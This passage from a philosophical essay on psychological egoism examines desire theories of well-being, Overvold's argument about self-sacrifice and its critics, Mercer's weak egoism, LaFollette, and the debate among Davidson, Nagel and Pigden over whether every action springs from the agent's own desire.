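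May, following the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, points out that any trouble of this kind also affects the opposing view. Someone who thinks that people have both egoistic and altruistic ultimate desires can attribute a rescue to concern and a theft to greed, and it is hard to think of behaviour that would count against her view. Egoism is in one respect easier to refute, because a single altruistic desire would be enough, whereas to refute the claim that *some* ultimate desires are altruistic, we would have to rule them out in everyone.

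May's most important reply is that a carefully stated egoism does exclude some desires, namely ultimate desires for anything other than the agent's own benefit, such as the madman's desire for the chimpanzees' tea party. These desires may be hard to detect, but we know what we would be looking for. Shaver says an egoist could, for example, look for evidence that people's desires for things other than their own welfare soon fade once those things stop contributing to it. He adds that nobody has yet produced such evidence.

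Even an egoist who appeals to hidden motives need not be making an empty claim. Feinberg admits that someone who thinks people always deceive themselves about their generosity has made no logical mistake. The first soldier may have wanted a hero's reputation without knowing it. Feinberg objects that so sweeping a claim needs a great deal of evidence, which this egoist does not have. Pointing out that the soldier did what he most wanted does not help her, because he would have done that whether he wanted a reputation or only wanted the others to live.

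## Whether self-sacrifice is possible if a person's good is getting what she wants

Some philosophers hold, for reasons unrelated to egoism, that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. If they are right, the egoist has a substantive premise about what makes a life go well. But many critics think this premise would commit the egoist to the startling conclusion that nobody can knowingly and voluntarily make a sacrifice.

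### The desire theory of well-being

Happiness, health, friends and achievements seem to make a person's life go better, while pain and an early death make it go worse. In an essay in *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (Miller and Williams 1982), the philosopher Mark Overvold calls this a "motley collection" and asks why all these things matter. According to the desire theory, they matter because people want the first group of things and want to avoid the second.

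The desire theory also explains why the same thing can be good for one person and not for another. If music were good for everyone regardless of what they wanted, a concert would benefit even a man who had always found music boring. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes Peter Railton's remark that this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The theory also has an advantage over hedonism. If Pam is pleased only because she wrongly believes that Jim is safe, the desire theorist can still say that things have gone badly for her.

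People sometimes want what is bad for them because they have their facts wrong. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, describes choosing a flight by comparing prices, departure times and layovers. If he is mistaken about a layover, he may prefer the worse flight. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and kept them vividly in mind. In 1972, for example, Richard Brandt identified a person's welfare with what she would most want to do if she were fully informed and her desires were rational.

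### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that theories like Brandt's make self-sacrifice impossible. As Mariqueo-Russell (2023) summarises in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Overvold set three conditions for an act of self-sacrifice. The agent must act voluntarily, she must foresee that the act will cost her some well-being, and she must have had an alternative that she correctly believed would be better for her. We usually keep the term for serious losses, but Overvold did not need to add this condition, because his argument, if sound, shows that these theories rule out small sacrifices too.

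In outline, it runs:

(1) A person who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do.

(2) If she also knows the relevant facts, she does what she would most want to do if fully informed.

(3) According to the theory, what she would most want to do if fully informed is best for her.

(4) So a person who acts voluntarily and knows the relevant facts does what is best for her.

(5) So nobody voluntarily and knowingly does what is worse for her, as self-sacrifice requires.

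(6) But self-sacrifice is possible.

(7) So the theory is false.

Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons get their education and lead happy lives. If the father knew all this would happen, the theory implies that dying was best for him. On this theory, his death would have been bad for him only if something had gone wrong, for instance if the insurer had refused to pay and he would have chosen to live had he known.

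An egoist can accept the argument as far as (5) and deny (6), but then she needs a better reason to believe the theory than we have to believe that the father gave something up. Brandt did not think he had such a reason. He accepted Overvold's criticism and agreed that a person must have some desires whose fulfilment does not benefit her.

### Limiting the desires that count

Derek Parfit gave a separate reason for excluding some desires. In his example, retold in Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (2025), I talk to a stranger on a train and come to want her to recover from an illness. She recovers, but we never meet again and I never hear of it. If fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it, her recovery makes my life better, which many philosophers find hard to believe. Barrett finds it no easier to believe if I still want her to recover and learn that she has.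 Her recovery seems to have too little to do with me to make my life better.

Overvold's remedy is to count a desire toward a person's good only if what she desires could not come about at a given time unless she existed then. My desire to be free from pain counts, because I must exist to be free from pain. The desires for the stranger's recovery and for the sons to go to college don't count, because the stranger can recover without me and the sons can go to college without their father.

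This limit is easy to evade. A man who wants "my present wife" to be happy wants something that requires him to be alive, because if he died, she would be his widow. Overvold therefore adds that the man must want it because of his own part in it. To find what is best for the father, we ask what he would choose if he had no desires for things that could happen without him. Presumably he would choose to live, so his death was a sacrifice.

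Overvold points out that his limit also makes egoism a significant claim again. If a person's good includes only the fulfilment of desires about herself, egoists have to show that people ultimately want only things like their own health, happiness or good character.

But the limit seems to exclude too much. Heathwood argues that if what I most want tonight is for my team to win, then a win is good for me in at least one respect, although the team could have won even if I didn't exist. The limit also seems to include too much. Barrett cites David Velleman's objection that I can't do my duty unless I exist, so if I want above all to do it, the theory implies that doing it is good for me even if it ruins me. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt calls the limit counterintuitive and rejects the desire theory altogether.

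Barrett identifies the desires that determine a person's good by asking for whose sake she wants something. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and Barrett takes this to be a basic feature of the desire, like its strength. On this view, something is good for me to the extent that I want it for my own sake. Connie Rosati had objected that a related theory of Stephen Darwall's may be circular, since wanting something for a person's sake may just be wanting it because it would be good for her. Barrett replies that a parent can want a grown-up child to become a better person, for the child's own sake, while believing that this will make the child worse off.

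Barrett's theory does not help the egoist. In his terms, egoism is the claim that whatever people ultimately want, they want for their own sake. His theory specifies which desires benefit a person when fulfilled, but leaves open whether she has any others.

### Heathwood's defence of the unrestricted theory

In his 2011 article, Heathwood argues that a desire theorist can count every desire and still allow for self-sacrifice. Step (3) ranks the lives open to a person by how much she now wants each one, or would want it if informed, an approach Heathwood calls Life Preferentism. He prefers Desire Satisfactionism, which ranks lives by how well each would fulfil the desires she would have while living it.

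The father in Overvold's example may prefer to die when he makes the choice, even though living would be much better for him. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose his desire to send his sons to college has a strength of 50. If he dies, he gains 50 but loses 10 through the frustrated desires of his last moments, which leaves 40. If he lives, he loses 50 because his sons do not go and another 40 through spells of guilt. But he also lives for thirty more years, and in each of them his fulfilled desires outweigh his frustrated ones by 10, so his total is 300 − 90 = 210.

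Heathwood argues that a father could vividly understand this and still not prefer to live, because people can know exactly what they will want later without being moved by it now, as when someone puts off going to the dentist. Such a person need not be weak-willed. Suppose an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence while everyone else is miserable, and she will want the decadence and not mind the misery. In the second, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and she will not care that they do. The first life would fulfil far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

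Heathwood has another reason for giving up Life Preferentism. People's preferences among whole lives change as they get older, so the theory would imply that the same life is good overall at one time and bad overall at another.

The father's death is a sacrifice on this view because he loses so much of his future. But some sacrifices involve no later loss. In an example from Heathwood's 2019 article, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you're full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening but never wish you had chosen differently. It looks as though you gave something up, yet you most wanted your friend to have the slice, and you went on wanting that afterward.

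To deal with such cases, Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". In one sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to bring about, for any reason. In the other, she wants only what attracts her, so that she views the prospect with some enthusiasm. In the first sense, you wanted your friend to have the slice, but you were attracted to eating it yourself. Heathwood thinks only desires of the second kind affect well-being, so on his view you acted against your own interest.

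If he is right, Overvold's argument uses "want" in two different senses. Overvold says in a note that he uses the word broadly enough to cover any motive, including a sense of duty, and in that sense (1) is hard to deny. But Railton's point about alienation, which made the desire theory appealing, supports (3) only if wanting something involves being attracted to it. An egoist who borrowed (1) to (5) would make the same mistake.

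Mariqueo-Russell doubts that the distinction solves the problem. A parent may feel real enthusiasm for a sacrifice that saves her children from terrible harm. Heathwood can reply that if the sacrifice kills her, she still loses the rest of her life, as Overvold's father does. A harder case is someone with anhedonia, who may feel little enthusiasm for anything he pursues. It is hard to believe that getting what he pursues never does him any good.

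Mariqueo-Russell prefers to reject (1), arguing that a weaker desire sometimes moves us more than a stronger one. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel all along that he would much rather be in the park. On this view he is right, and he is worse off for having acted on the weaker desire. In severe depression, the strength of a person's desire does seem to differ from the strength of his motivation. Mariqueo-Russell cites a man who had electroshock therapy in the hope of getting to his son's wedding and was heartbroken when he still could not get out of bed.

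All these replies keep Overvold's definition of self-sacrifice. Rosati offers a different one, on which self-interest and self-sacrifice need not be opposed. She thinks Overvold's critics and followers have conflated deciding which desires bear on a person's welfare with explaining how that person can sacrifice herself, so a desire theorist may be able to allow for self-sacrifice whichever desires she counts toward welfare. This fits some ordinary ways of talking, since we might say that a woman sacrificed her career for her children and not take it back on learning that she was happier at home. Heathwood, by contrast, thinks that giving money to charity is not literally a sacrifice if guilt would have made the person worse off for keeping it.

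### Benefit as a result and benefit as a motive

If all these replies failed and dying was best for the father, the egoist would have an argument for the last of Kraut's three claims, that no one acts for another's sake when she expects to be worse off for it. But the father could still have died for his sons' sake. To rule that out, the egoist has to show that he chose to die *because* it was best for him.

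Overvold himself insisted on this difference. In his 1982 essay, he requires any account of self-interest to allow that an act can be both unselfish and best for the agent. In Heathwood's example, Alice spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen instead of going dancing with her friends, because she thinks it right. If she would have spent the whole evening dancing but wishing she were at the soup kitchen, then the soup kitchen was probably better for her, but that is not why she went. A person can also act for her own benefit and fail to get it, as when a cyclist goes out for a pleasant ride and is caught in the rain.

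Thomas Schwartz, another contributor to the Miller and Williams volume, thinks the desire theory amounts to a form of psychological egoism. He concedes that a person might prefer only what is good for him without seeking it for that reason, but doubts that this could happen in every case if the connection between preference and good were true by definition. Yet a result that follows by definition need not be anyone's aim. Winning a race means beating the other runners, but a runner who knows this may still run only for the prize money, without wanting to beat anyone.

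The desire theory also reverses the explanation that the egoist needs. According to the unrestricted theory, the sons' education is good for their father because he wants it, whereas the egoist needs him to want it because it is good for him. But this benefit, like the uneasiness that Hutcheson discussed, depends on his already wanting them to be educated. Someone might start supporting a football team to have something to hope for, but if he succeeds, he will want the team to win.

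An egoist might say instead that the father aimed to fulfil his own desires as such. If Life Preferentism is true, this means only that he was trying to get what he most preferred, which was for his sons to go to college. If Desire Satisfactionism is true, it is a substantive claim about his motives, because he could have aimed to get as much as possible of what he wanted over his whole life. But with that aim, he should have stayed alive, and the Samaritan should have chosen decadence.

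## The argument that motives are intelligible only through an end for oneself

Brown (1979) supposes in *Psychological Egoism Revisited* that most philosophers regard egoism as one of the more simple-minded fallacies in the history of philosophy. He describes it as a blend of cynicism about ideals, a vague sense of scientific method and conceptual confusion. It keeps reappearing among first-year students, and their instructors enjoy refuting it. According to his own summary in *Abstracts of Published Academic Papers*, the philosopher Mark Mercer allows that egoism "might well be false", but argues in a 1998 paper that many popular objections to it are fallacious.

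Three years later, Mercer's *In Defence Of Weak Psychological Egoism* (2001) defended a weaker thesis, that whenever people act intentionally, they at least expect their action to achieve some self-regarding end. He bases this mainly on what it takes to understand why someone acted, not on a definition of "good" or "self-interest".

### What weak egoism concedes

Mercer calls his thesis weak psychological egoism. According to strong psychological egoism, people always act *intending* to achieve a self-regarding end. Suppose Pam expects her colleagues to admire her for rescuing Jim from a fire. She fits both theses if she goes in partly to win their admiration, but only weak egoism if she goes in solely to get Jim out and expects the admiration as a side effect.

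Mercer claims only that people have this expectation, and so avoids the mistake that Tilley found in John Clarke. Clarke inferred from people's expectation of relief that they act for the sake of it.

Kraut imagines someone who follows the rule of doing only what is best for himself. Even this man could have altruistic motives for much or all of what he does, because an act that is best for him may also help somebody else, and he may do it partly for that reason. Weak egoism is less demanding than his rule. It requires only that Pam expect to achieve *some* end of her own, so she could look forward to a moment of pride while knowing that months of skin grafts will far outweigh it. Weak egoism therefore allows self-sacrifice as well as altruism, and it implies none of the three egoistic claims that Kraut distinguishes.

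Even strong egoism, as Mercer words it, does not imply that Pam wants Jim's safety only as a means. She could intend both her own benefit and Jim's, each for its own sake. Strong egoism is closer to the claim that no one acts for another person's sake alone.

Mercer's views on ethics fit this concession. In *Abstracts of Academic Papers in Preparation*, he says that a commitment to act ethically can come from a love of ethics for its own sake, and that ethical commitments are other-regarding. He thinks this love is often wise, but foolish in someone it brings trouble and misery. So he judges the love partly by its effects on the person who has it, without supposing that she loves ethics because of those effects.

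The strength of weak egoism depends on which ends count as self-regarding. Shaver notes that philosophers disagree about this, although a desire for one's own pleasure clearly qualifies and a desire for other people's welfare clearly doesn't. If Pam's aim of leading Jim out *herself* qualified, weak egoism would be nearly trivial, since anyone who acts intentionally means to do something herself. But Mercer says that his doctrine must ultimately be judged by empirical evidence. He therefore needs "self-regarding end" to mean something like pride, comfort or esteem, because a person could conceivably act without expecting any of these.

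### From understanding an action to expecting a benefit

Suppose a woman spends an afternoon on a beach turning stones flat side down. We ask her why, and she says the stones were flat side up. She has told us what moved her, but we still don't understand why it mattered to her. If she adds that the work calms her nerves, her behaviour makes sense.

Mercer makes a similar claim about motives in general. To understand why someone acted, he says, we need to understand the force of the consideration that moved her, and we do this by finding a self-regarding end that she associates with acting on it. The argument can be set out in five steps:

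(1) Whenever someone acts intentionally, some consideration moves her.

(2) To understand her motive, we have to understand the force this consideration has for her.

(3) We can understand its force only by finding a self-regarding end that she expects to achieve by acting on it.

(4) Every intentional action has a motive that we could in principle understand.

(5) So whenever someone acts intentionally, she expects to achieve some self-regarding end.

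Mercer's main idea is in (2) and (3). Something like (4) has to connect what we need in order to understand people with what is actually in their minds. Without that connection, Pam might have no self-regarding end and simply be baffling.

In Pam's case, the consideration is that Jim is trapped. Twenty of her colleagues in the street know this as well as she does, but they stay where they are. So this does not fully explain why Pam went in. Suppose we then learn that she has always wanted to be someone who keeps her head in a crisis, or that she dreads coming to work and seeing Jim's empty desk. We now seem to understand why his danger moved her but not the others.

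This is a better argument than the one from the ownership of motives. MacIntyre's egoist required only that a motive correspond to some desire of the agent's, and a desire for Jim's safety meets that requirement. Mercer requires a self-regarding end, so his conclusion, unlike the egoist's, excludes a rescuer who expects nothing for herself.

But even if the argument succeeds, weak egoism remains an empirical thesis, open to counterexample. Mercer claims "excellent a priori reasons" for accepting it and for building psychological theories around it, but he allows that evidence could overturn it. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar organ may similarly presume that it has a function and organise her research around finding one, although some features, such as male nipples, have no obvious function. If (3) and (4) were strictly necessary truths, no evidence could overturn (5), so Mercer must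 treat at least one of them as a presumption.

An argument of this kind also depends on there being no other way to understand people. Mercer encountered this problem in earlier work on Donald Davidson, who thought that we could not interpret a speaker whose beliefs were massively mistaken. Mercer and a co-author replied in 1991 that we could, because what a belief is about depends on events that other people can in principle identify. One could reply to step (3) in the same way, that we can understand why a consideration moves someone without finding an end that she has for herself. PhilArchive lists only three works that cite Mercer's paper, two of them encyclopedia entries, so this reply has hardly been explored in print.

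### Whether "he was in pain" is explanation enough

A man on a train gives his last painkillers to a stranger. When we ask him why, he says, "He was in pain." Most of us would ask nothing more. Someone might still reasonably ask why this man helped when the other passengers, who could also see that the stranger was in pain, did not. The answer may be that he is soft-hearted, or that he gets migraines and knows what they are like. Neither answer mentions anything he expects to gain.

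Another of Mercer's views makes it harder for him to dismiss such answers. He holds that when we explain an action by the agent's reasons, we give a dispositional explanation, like saying that a vase broke because it was fragile. He thinks such explanations have as much force for actions as they have elsewhere. "Pam cares about people in danger" describes a disposition. It helps explain why Jim's danger moved her but not her colleagues, without mentioning an end for herself.

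Mercer could reply that we have learned only that such things move Pam, not what she saw in the rescue. But she can tell us that too. Jim would die if nobody fetched him, and that would be terrible for him. The point of an action can be a benefit to somebody else. The woman on the beach puzzled us because we could not see the point of turning the stones, and we would have understood her just as well if she had said that small crabs shelter under the flat sides and would otherwise die in the sun.

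Bernard Williams's madman raises a different difficulty. He wants chimpanzees to have a tea party in a cathedral, and it is hard to see what good he thinks this would do anyone. Mercer might say that he must expect to enjoy the party, or at least the planning. But if he could want the party without expecting any such enjoyment, then either we can understand him without finding a self-regarding end, and (3) is false, or we cannot understand him at all, and (4) is false.

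### Where explanations stop

Tilley describes a woman called Claire who wants to take aspirin to get rid of a pain, and who wants to be rid of the pain for no further reason. Nobody finds this mysterious, and under Mercer's method the explanation would stop here too, since Claire's end is self-regarding. But if her own relief can matter to her without a further end, it is not obvious why Jim's safety could not matter to Pam in the same way.

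People are not always concerned for their own good. This counts against a reply the weak egoist might make, that such concern needs no explanation because everybody has it. Many twenty-year-olds are unmoved by the thought of being poor at seventy, while others start saving. The natural explanation of why the thought moves the savers is that they care about their future, which is the same kind of explanation as saying that Pam cares about Jim.

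A second answer is that a person feels her own pain and does not feel anyone else's. This may explain why Claire's headache moves her so directly, but it doesn't explain why Pam's future pride should move her, because she is not feeling it when she decides to go in. She can only think about it, just as she can only think about what will happen to Jim. If the thought of her pride can move her without a further end, we need a reason to believe that the thought of Jim's death cannot.

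Mercer's view of reasons does not supply one. He sides with Williams against John McDowell in holding that a consideration gives someone a reason to act only if it connects with one of her pro-attitudes. "Pro-attitude" is Davidson's term for any state that favours an action, including wants, values and a sense of duty. This would explain why something in Pam has to respond to Jim's danger before it can give her a reason to act. But her concern for Jim is itself a pro-attitude. Thomas Nagel argued that some reasons do not depend on the agent's prior desires, but an altruist can reject (3) without accepting that claim. She can agree that Pam had to care about something and hold that Pam cared about Jim.

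### Whether the standard already assumes egoism

Step (3) is appealing partly because a complete lack of satisfaction would sometimes puzzle us. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette (1988) describes a woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy and will doubtless be satisfied afterwards. He asks what sense we could make of someone who regularly said that doing things for the love of her life made her absolutely miserable.

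We would find her hard to understand, as weak egoism predicts, but the reason may be that we would start to doubt whether she loved her husband. People are usually glad when someone they love is happy, so their gladness is a sign of love. Mercer's argument works only if the expected gladness helps explain why his happiness matters to her, but it seems more likely that she expects to be glad because his happiness already matters to her.

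The same problem arises for any benefit that Mercer could hope to find in every case. In Tilley's example, someone wants trees to grow on Mars. The only benefits she is bound to expect are the relief and joy that Hutcheson discussed. These depend on her already having the desire, so they cannot explain why the idea of trees on Mars first appealed to her.

Mercer also has to explain how a self-regarding end can make a consideration matter to an agent without being one of the agent's aims. If the prospect of admiration made Jim's danger matter to Pam, she seems to have gone in at least partly for the admiration, as strong egoism requires. If the prospect made no difference, learning of it does not help us understand why she went.

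Perhaps Pam acts only on the condition that she expects to benefit. A man on a tight budget buys a novel only if he can afford it, but he does not buy it to stay within his budget. Pam might be willing to help Jim for his own sake, but only if there is something in it for her. This would be a middle position between weak and strong egoism. Still, we understand why the man bought the novel when we learn that he wanted to read it. That he could afford it explains why he did not refrain. To show that everybody has a condition like Pam's, Mercer would need evidence about when people refuse to help.

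An explanation that ends in a benefit to the agent may also seem more complete than it is because we are used to such explanations. Schmid (2010) observes in *Philosophical Egoism* that people tend to treat egoism as natural and altruism as suspect because egoism fits their usual theories of behaviour better. If that is why we are satisfied once we have found a benefit to Pam in the rescue, our satisfaction is weak evidence for (3).

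In *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, Brunero reports Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's argument that psychologists can always invent an "internal reward" for a helper, such as a warm feeling or the avoidance of guilt or painful memories. We could invent one for Pam without knowing anything about her, but Mercer's thesis requires that she actually expected the reward.

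Mercer allows that Pam may have acted for Jim's sake, so he does not assume full egoism. But in (3) he assumes that her concern for Jim could not make the rescue intelligible unless she also expected something for herself. Someone who thinks "he was in pain" can be a complete explanation has no reason to grant this, and the cases of the stones, the painkillers and the meal do not give one.

### LaFollette on motives that last

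LaFollette defends a different link between action and satisfaction. He holds that people continue an activity only if it actually serves what they take to be their self-interest. Shaver lists him and Mercer among the defenders of weakened forms of egoism, along with Gregory Kavka, who held that people rarely act unselfishly.

This differs from weak egoism in two ways. It concerns activities that people continue, whereas Mercer's thesis covers every intentional act, and it requires that the person actually be satisfied, whatever she expected. Pam's rescue of Jim therefore doesn't test it, because she could rescue him once, expecting nothing and getting nothing, without contradicting LaFollette. If she served in a volunteer fire brigade for twenty years, LaFollette would predict that she gets some satisfaction from it, though he would not conclude that this is why she serves.

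LaFollette illustrates the thesis with a woman who enjoys meat but becomes convinced that she ought to be a vegetarian. At first she acts from duty, against taste and habit. She may get some satisfaction from doing what she thinks is right, but he doubts that this will be enough for long. If all goes well, within a few months her new diet seems normal and she follows it from inclination. If she never comes to like it, she will eventually give it up. She may then feel guilty about her weakness, or persuade herself that the arguments for vegetarianism were mistaken.

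LaFollette supports the thesis mostly on empirical grounds. He appeals to ordinary observation, to what psychologists say about behaviour, and to the idea that the human species could not have survived without this tendency. But he also suggests that many philosophers might find the thesis trivially true, and he quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that the Law of Effect must be part of any adequate explanation of behaviour. According to this law, creatures repeat actions that are followed by reward.

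The law, as Dennett states it, does not establish LaFollette's thesis, because unrewarded actions need not stop just because rewarded ones are repeated. It is also unclear what counts as a reward. If a reward is anything that makes a creature more likely to repeat an action, then Jim's safety could be a reward for Pam even if it did nothing for her self-interest. If a reward has to benefit her, we need evidence that people give up activities that do not benefit them.

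A possible counterexample is a man who nurses his father through ten years of dementia out of duty and finds it wretched. LaFollette could say that the son must be avoiding guilt. But if avoiding guilt counts as satisfaction, the vegetarian should be able to keep to her diet without coming to like it, since she would feel guilty about giving it up. LaFollette predicts that she will fail, so he needs a more demanding notion of satisfaction, and the son looks like a real exception under that notion.

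Even if LaFollette is right about what keeps people acting as they do, full egoism does not follow. Shaver makes a similar point about how desires begin. Perhaps infants want only their own good, learn that helping others brings it about, and later come to want to help for its own sake. A soldier who acquired his concern for others this way still wants to save them when he throws himself on the grenade. Similarly, Pam's enjoyment of her work with the fire brigade may keep her from resigning, while her aim on each call is to get people out.

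LaFollette's thesis also concerns what people do, which can change while their desires stay the same. The vegetarian who goes back to eating meat and feels guilty may want to spare animals as much as before.

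## Whether every action must spring from a desire of the agent's own

Most a priori arguments for egoism begin with the premise that whenever someone acts intentionally, she acts on a desire of her own. Critics often don't dispute this, since they can still say that Pam desired Jim's safety. But some philosophers think that a person can act without any desire of her own, or at least that her desire may play no part in explaining what she does. If they are right, these arguments fail regardless of what people desire.

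### Davidson on acting for a reason

The best support for the premise is an account of reasons that Donald Davidson published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Davidson explains the action by the man's favourable attitude towards turning on the light and his belief that flipping the switch will do it. If he lacked either, he would have no reason to flip the switch. Davidson calls such a pair the "primary reason" for an action, and holds that anyone who acts for a reason has one.

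When the man flips the switch, he also unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same act, but his desire for light does not explain why he alerted anyone. A reason explains an action only under some descriptions, because it has to show something the agent saw in the action.

The favourable attitude is called a pro attitude. According to *Pro-Attitude* (Wolfsdorf, 2020), British philosophers began using the term in the 1930s and 40s to discuss what "good" means, and Davidson brought it into the philosophy of action. The term covers wants, a sense of duty, urges, aesthetic principles, social conventions and passing fancies. A person with a pro attitude towards an action need not judge it worth doing. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worthwhile, even as he gives in.

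Davidson also argues that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose Pam has left her laptop upstairs and would like it back. This gives her a reason to go into the building, but when she goes in, she may be doing so only for Jim. The reason she acts on is the one she goes in *because* of, and Davidson thinks this "because" is the same one we use for ordinary causes. Many philosophers then believed that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a handbook chapter on the dispute, credits him with overturning that consensus.

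The other main support for the premise is the Humean view that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Charles Pigden illustrates this with ice cream in *A Niggle at Nagel*. You and I both believe there is some in the fridge, but this gives only me a reason to go and look, because I want ice cream and you don't. Similarly, if Pam's colleagues share all her relevant beliefs but stay in the street, the difference seems to lie in what she wants. But the difference may instead be a belief, if she alone thinks that she ought to go in.

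### Kraut's dilemma

Kraut, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, asks what "desire" means in the claim that we always act from desire. If it means whatever internal state moves a person to act, the claim is a tautology, and we learn nothing about human psychology from it. If it has its everyday sense, the claim is false, because people often say "I don't want to do this, but I think I ought to" and then do it. Suppose Pam is a fire warden who goes back into a building only out of duty. She has no desire, in the everyday sense, to climb the stairs, and she may dread it.

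Kraut also describes meeting a stranger whose appearance puts you off but who seems to be in pain or confused. You judge that you ought to offer help, and you do, though it will delay you. Kraut thinks your recognition of the stranger's need and your judgement that you ought to help fully explain the offer. He says that adding "I wanted to help him" would be misleading, because it would suggest that you expected something pleasant from helping.

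That last remark is too strong. Kraut himself argues that a parent can want her children to prosper after her death without expecting any pleasure from it, so wanting to help need not suggest pleasure either. There may be a sense of "desire" between "whatever moves us" and "longing". But the dilemma is still a problem for an egoist who switches between the two senses. If "desire" covers every pro attitude, the warden has a desire, but the egoist must then show that even a sense of duty aims at the agent's own good. It is easier to believe that every longing seeks some relief for the person who has it, but the warden acted without longing.

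Davidson recognised both uses of "want". He observes that saying someone wanted to do something tends to rule out duty as his reason, but that it is also natural to use the word for every pro attitude. If James goes to church to please his mother, we know that he has some pro attitude towards pleasing her, but an egoist still has to find out whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty.

Piper, in *The Problem of Moral Motivation*, presses a similar point against Humeans who explain away acts of conviction. Her example is an activist who gives his life to the liberation of his country, knowing it will not come in his lifetime. A Humean can always say that he was really satisfying a more immediate desire, perhaps for approval or martyrdom. Piper answers that if there is a fact about whether desire or conviction moved him, nobody can settle it by insisting that it was desire.

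### Nagel on desires that reasons produce

Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that a desire accompanies every intentional act but denies that the desire must help explain the act. What Nagel calls unmotivated desires, such as hunger, come over us, and we then think about how to satisfy them. Motivated desires are ones we arrive at for reasons. For example, a hungry woman who finds the fridge empty forms a desire to go to the shop.

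A hungry person's desire to go to the shop depends on her hunger, but Nagel thinks a motivated desire need not depend on an unmotivated one. Philippa Foot, who took up his argument, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. We can certainly say that he wants to avoid that hunger, but on Nagel's view we can say this simply because the thought of tomorrow has moved him to shop. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved. Similarly, a jury that convicts someone has necessarily reached a verdict, but reaching a verdict is not part of the reason it convicted.

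If this is right, we may sometimes attribute the desire that Davidson and the Humeans find behind every action only because the agent acted for a reason. Jim's danger gave Pam a reason to go in, she acted on it, and it follows that she wanted him safe. An egoist who then asks what Pam hoped to get from fulfilling this desire is wrong to begin with the desire, because it does not explain why Jim's danger moved her to act.

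Nagel's distinction differs from the one between ultimate and instrumental desires. The shopper may want to avoid tomorrow's hunger for its own sake, even though a reason led him to want it. Pam's desire for Jim's safety could likewise be motivated and ultimate. So an egoist cannot argue that because Pam had a reason for wanting Jim to be safe, she must have wanted it as a means to something else.

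### The Humean reply

Several prominent philosophers have relied on Nagel's argument, and Jonathan Dancy extended it to all desires. Pigden thinks the argument fails. John's being a son logically requires that he has or had parents, but nobody would infer that they did nothing to bring him into existence. Similarly, even if Pam's acting on her belief about the stairs entails that she wanted Jim safe, that desire may still have helped to cause her action.

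The parallel shows that Nagel needs a further premise. A verdict does not cause a conviction, whereas parents do cause their children, so we have to know which a desire resembles. Pigden thinks that "desire" is a causal concept, like "parent". On his analysis, to want something is to be in a state that disposes one to do whatever one believes will lead to it, and to remove whatever stands in the way. Someone who really wants to whistle while he works will take out his chewing gum. If Pam wanted Jim to be safe, she would have tried a ladder if the stairs had collapsed, and stood aside if a firefighter had offered to go in her place.

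Kraut's dilemma leaves out this middle sense of "desire." To say that Pam has such a disposition is to say more than that she climbed the stairs, so it is not a tautology. The disposition does not require longing either. The reluctant fire warden may be disposed to do whatever her duty requires while wishing it required something else.

To find out whether people ordinarily think of desires as causes, Pigden surveyed 65 students at Oxford Brookes University and 74 at the University of Otago in New Zealand. In one question, Alice flips a switch, believing that this will turn on the light. 72 per cent of the Oxford Brookes students and 89 per cent of the Otago students agreed that a desire for light caused her to flip it. In another question, one traffic police officer takes a bribe and a second refuses. Fewer students, 66 per cent at Oxford Brookes and 71 per cent at Otago, agreed that the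 stronger of two desires caused each officer's choice, which in the honest officer's case was the desire to do her duty.

The figures may be lower because students were reluctant to call a sense of duty a desire, as Kraut would expect. But the question combined claims about two people and about the strength of their desires, so they could have rejected it for other reasons. The survey, as Pigden says, tests only what people commonly take desires to be.

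Pigden's analysis also creates a problem for egoists who want an a priori proof. He accepts that someone could do one thing because she believed it would lead to a result, without being disposed to do anything else to bring that result about. He calls this psychologically weird, but finds no contradiction in it. If he is right, the claim that every action needs a desire in this fuller sense is a claim about human psychology, and we cannot know it merely by reflecting on what an action is.

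A Humean can keep the premise and still reject egoism, as Pigden does. He thinks altruism is obviously possible, since some people have altruistic desires. He disagrees with Nagel about people who lack them. Nagel wants to show that another person's suffering gives everybody a reason to help, so that someone who is unmoved by it is making a mistake. Pigden answers that such a person may be merely hard-hearted. Pigden and Nagel can agree that Pam went in for Jim's sake, but disagree about whether a colleague who did not care about Jim was irrational.

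### Philosophical egoism

The Humean premise leads to what Hollis calls philosophical egoism. In a 1998 book quoted by Schmid, he states the thesis as the claim that only Adam's wants move Adam, and only Eve's wants move Eve. Eve would fit this thesis even if she wanted only for Adam to flourish.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued for much the same thesis in 1892. All our imagining and willing is our own, he wrote, so each of us can pursue only our own goals. Objects exist for us only when they enter our minds, and other people's interests can likewise affect us only through our own interests. Simmel thought we can will another person's good, but only by making that person's interests our own, so he did not conclude that altruism is impossible.

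Simmel's comparison with thought does not show that I must adopt another person's wish before I can act on it. The wish cannot influence me unless I am somehow aware of it, but I can be aware of it without adopting it. A chess player who sees that her opponent wants to take her queen does not start wanting him to take it.

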